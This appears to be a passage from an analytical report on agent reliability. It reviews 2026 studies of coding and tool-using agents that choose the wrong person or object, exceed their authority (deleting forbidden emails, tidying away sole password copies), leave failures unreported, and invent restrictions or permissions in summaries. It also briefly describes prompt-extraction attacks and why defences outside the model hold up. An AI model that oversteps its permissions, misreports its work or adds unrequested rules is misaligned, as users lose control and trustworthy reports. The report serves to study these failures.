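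A separate test supports the advice to put checks outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a program can search a reply for a secret it knows more easily than it can check whether an email is the one the user wanted to send.

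### Mistakes made before the call

The field study's definition of a changed call leaves out mistakes the model makes before it writes the call, such as choosing the wrong object or doing more than the user wanted. These and other mistakes unrelated to quoting may well outnumber changed calls. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,864 bug reports about three coding agents. Problems with running commands made up 25.0% of the reports, and quoting can account for only some of those problems.

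Suppose a user asks an agent to "email Alex about the launch". The agent chooses the email tool and fills in every field in a valid format, but uses the wrong Alex's address. An argument array or a typed API would pass on that address unchanged. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested such requests with 60 tasks, five models and six ways of choosing an action. The models picked the right tool in all 1,800 runs. With the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong person, document or event in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

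About a third of those errors came from tasks with no single right answer, where any action counted as wrong. Most of the others came from calendar tasks, where the agent had to pick one of several similar events. Tasks with several versions of a document caused no errors, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

The other two methods allowed an action only when the evidence clearly favoured one candidate. This eliminated wrong choices, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 74% to 31.7% with one method and 26.0% with the other. Only about 8% of the tasks were ambiguous, so the agent could have completed most of the tasks on which it didn't act.

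Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied vague instructions for maintenance work, such as deleting old branches. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks and ran five combinations of agent and model without approval prompts. Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it took some action.

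The results depended most on how clearly the instruction named its target. When it named one object exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. With the vaguest wording, this fell to 8.6%. Agents were almost as likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when there were none (65.5%).

These agents used smaller or older models than the best now available, so the rates may have improved. The harness also mattered. The same OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool.

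Stating the limits of a task can help too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of one set of scenarios, but in none of them when the prompt spelled out what it could do. Spelling this out supplies missing information, which escaping can't do. Quotation marks, for example, couldn't have filled Steam's empty variable.

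### Instructions lost between agents

When one agent hands work to another, it usually writes a note or summary, which may be all the second agent sees. Several studies from the second half of 2026 measure what information is lost in the handoff, though mostly on invented tasks.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, began with requests that an agent must not yet carry out, such as sending a document that lacks a security approval. In all 1,296 trials, a reviewing model correctly identified the obstacle. A separate step then wrote a note for an executing model, which couldn't see the full policy. The results depended on how that note came about:

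| How the requirement reached the note | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised through several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the executor asked to send the document. A shell changes a command by removing or altering characters. In a note like this one, the important words can remain even though the approval no longer reads as a requirement, so comparing the two texts word by word could miss the change.

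Sun and colleagues also took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executors, which chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full requirement to the notes reduced this to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6%, but the notes stayed damaged for any later reader. The test conditions deliberately put pressure on the requirement, and a single model response simulated each chain of summaries, so the rates don't show how often this happens in practice.

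*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured losses in a system where a main agent passes coding work to a second agent through two text fields, one for the task and one for its context. Sometimes the main agent knew a detail that the program needed but left it out of every call. This could happen even if both fields arrived unchanged. On a compliance review task, programs with such an omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

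Information can also go missing on the way back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search agent that couldn't open a web page and didn't report the failure, so the agent in charge kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. This omission is as hard to notice as a silent change, though no parser caused it.

There is more evidence about *compaction*, in which an agent summarises a long session and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

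Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summaries kept only 17% of such side instructions on average. Those tests added an instruction to about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated text, which probably explains much of the difference. In another experiment, an agent was allowed to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. It deleted none before compaction but deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. Even when the user repeated the instruction after compaction, so that it reached the model intact, the agent broke it in 13 sessions.

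Summaries can also add rules or permissions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found invented or exaggerated restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries by two small open models, and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. One summary treated a withdrawn approval as still valid. A shell can also insert text, as in history expansion, but only by a rule that someone can look up or switch off.

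Some developers try to mark a summary as quoted text with a plain-language notice. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) mentions the agent Hermes, which precedes each summary with a request that the model treat it as background and not as active instructions. This notice has the same purpose as quotation marks, but it works only if the model complies.

Avoiding repeated summaries seems more promising. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents learn the hidden rules of small games, each passing a 300-character note to the next. For all six models tested, the chain learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. Letting each writer consult the full record of earlier games, instead of only the previous note, recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, with notes of the same length. These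 notes contained rules the agents had worked out, not a user's instructions, so the result may not carry over. But the remedy resembles sending a command in a file, because both use the original text instead of a processed copy.

None of these studies counts how often instructions disappear between separate agents in ordinary work, so nobody can yet compare that rate with the field study's rate of changed calls.

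### What the old bugs explain

The escaping model is exact when a parser with known rules reads a character differently than the writer intended, and escaping the character correctly or bypassing the parser fixes the failure. It fits QuoteBench's wrapper, PowerShell's lost quotation marks and the merged backslashes in Git Bash. It also fits a command that the AI model escaped incorrectly for a known shell.

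Prompt injection is only analogous to an escaping bug. As in SQL injection, data acts as an instruction, which is a good reason to keep untrusted text away from powerful tools. But the analogy is misleading if it suggests that the right delimiter or escaping function would make the text safe. The comparison is even looser for a requirement that weakens when work is handed over. There is still a writer and a reader, but no rule predicts what the writer will leave out or how the reader will interpret the rest.

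The comparison with escaping bugs doesn't explain why an agent messages the wrong Alex, guesses which branch to delete or acts on an approval that nobody gave. Every parser may have read the agent's calls correctly in these cases. Preventing such errors takes better information, a question to the user or a limit on what the agent can do.
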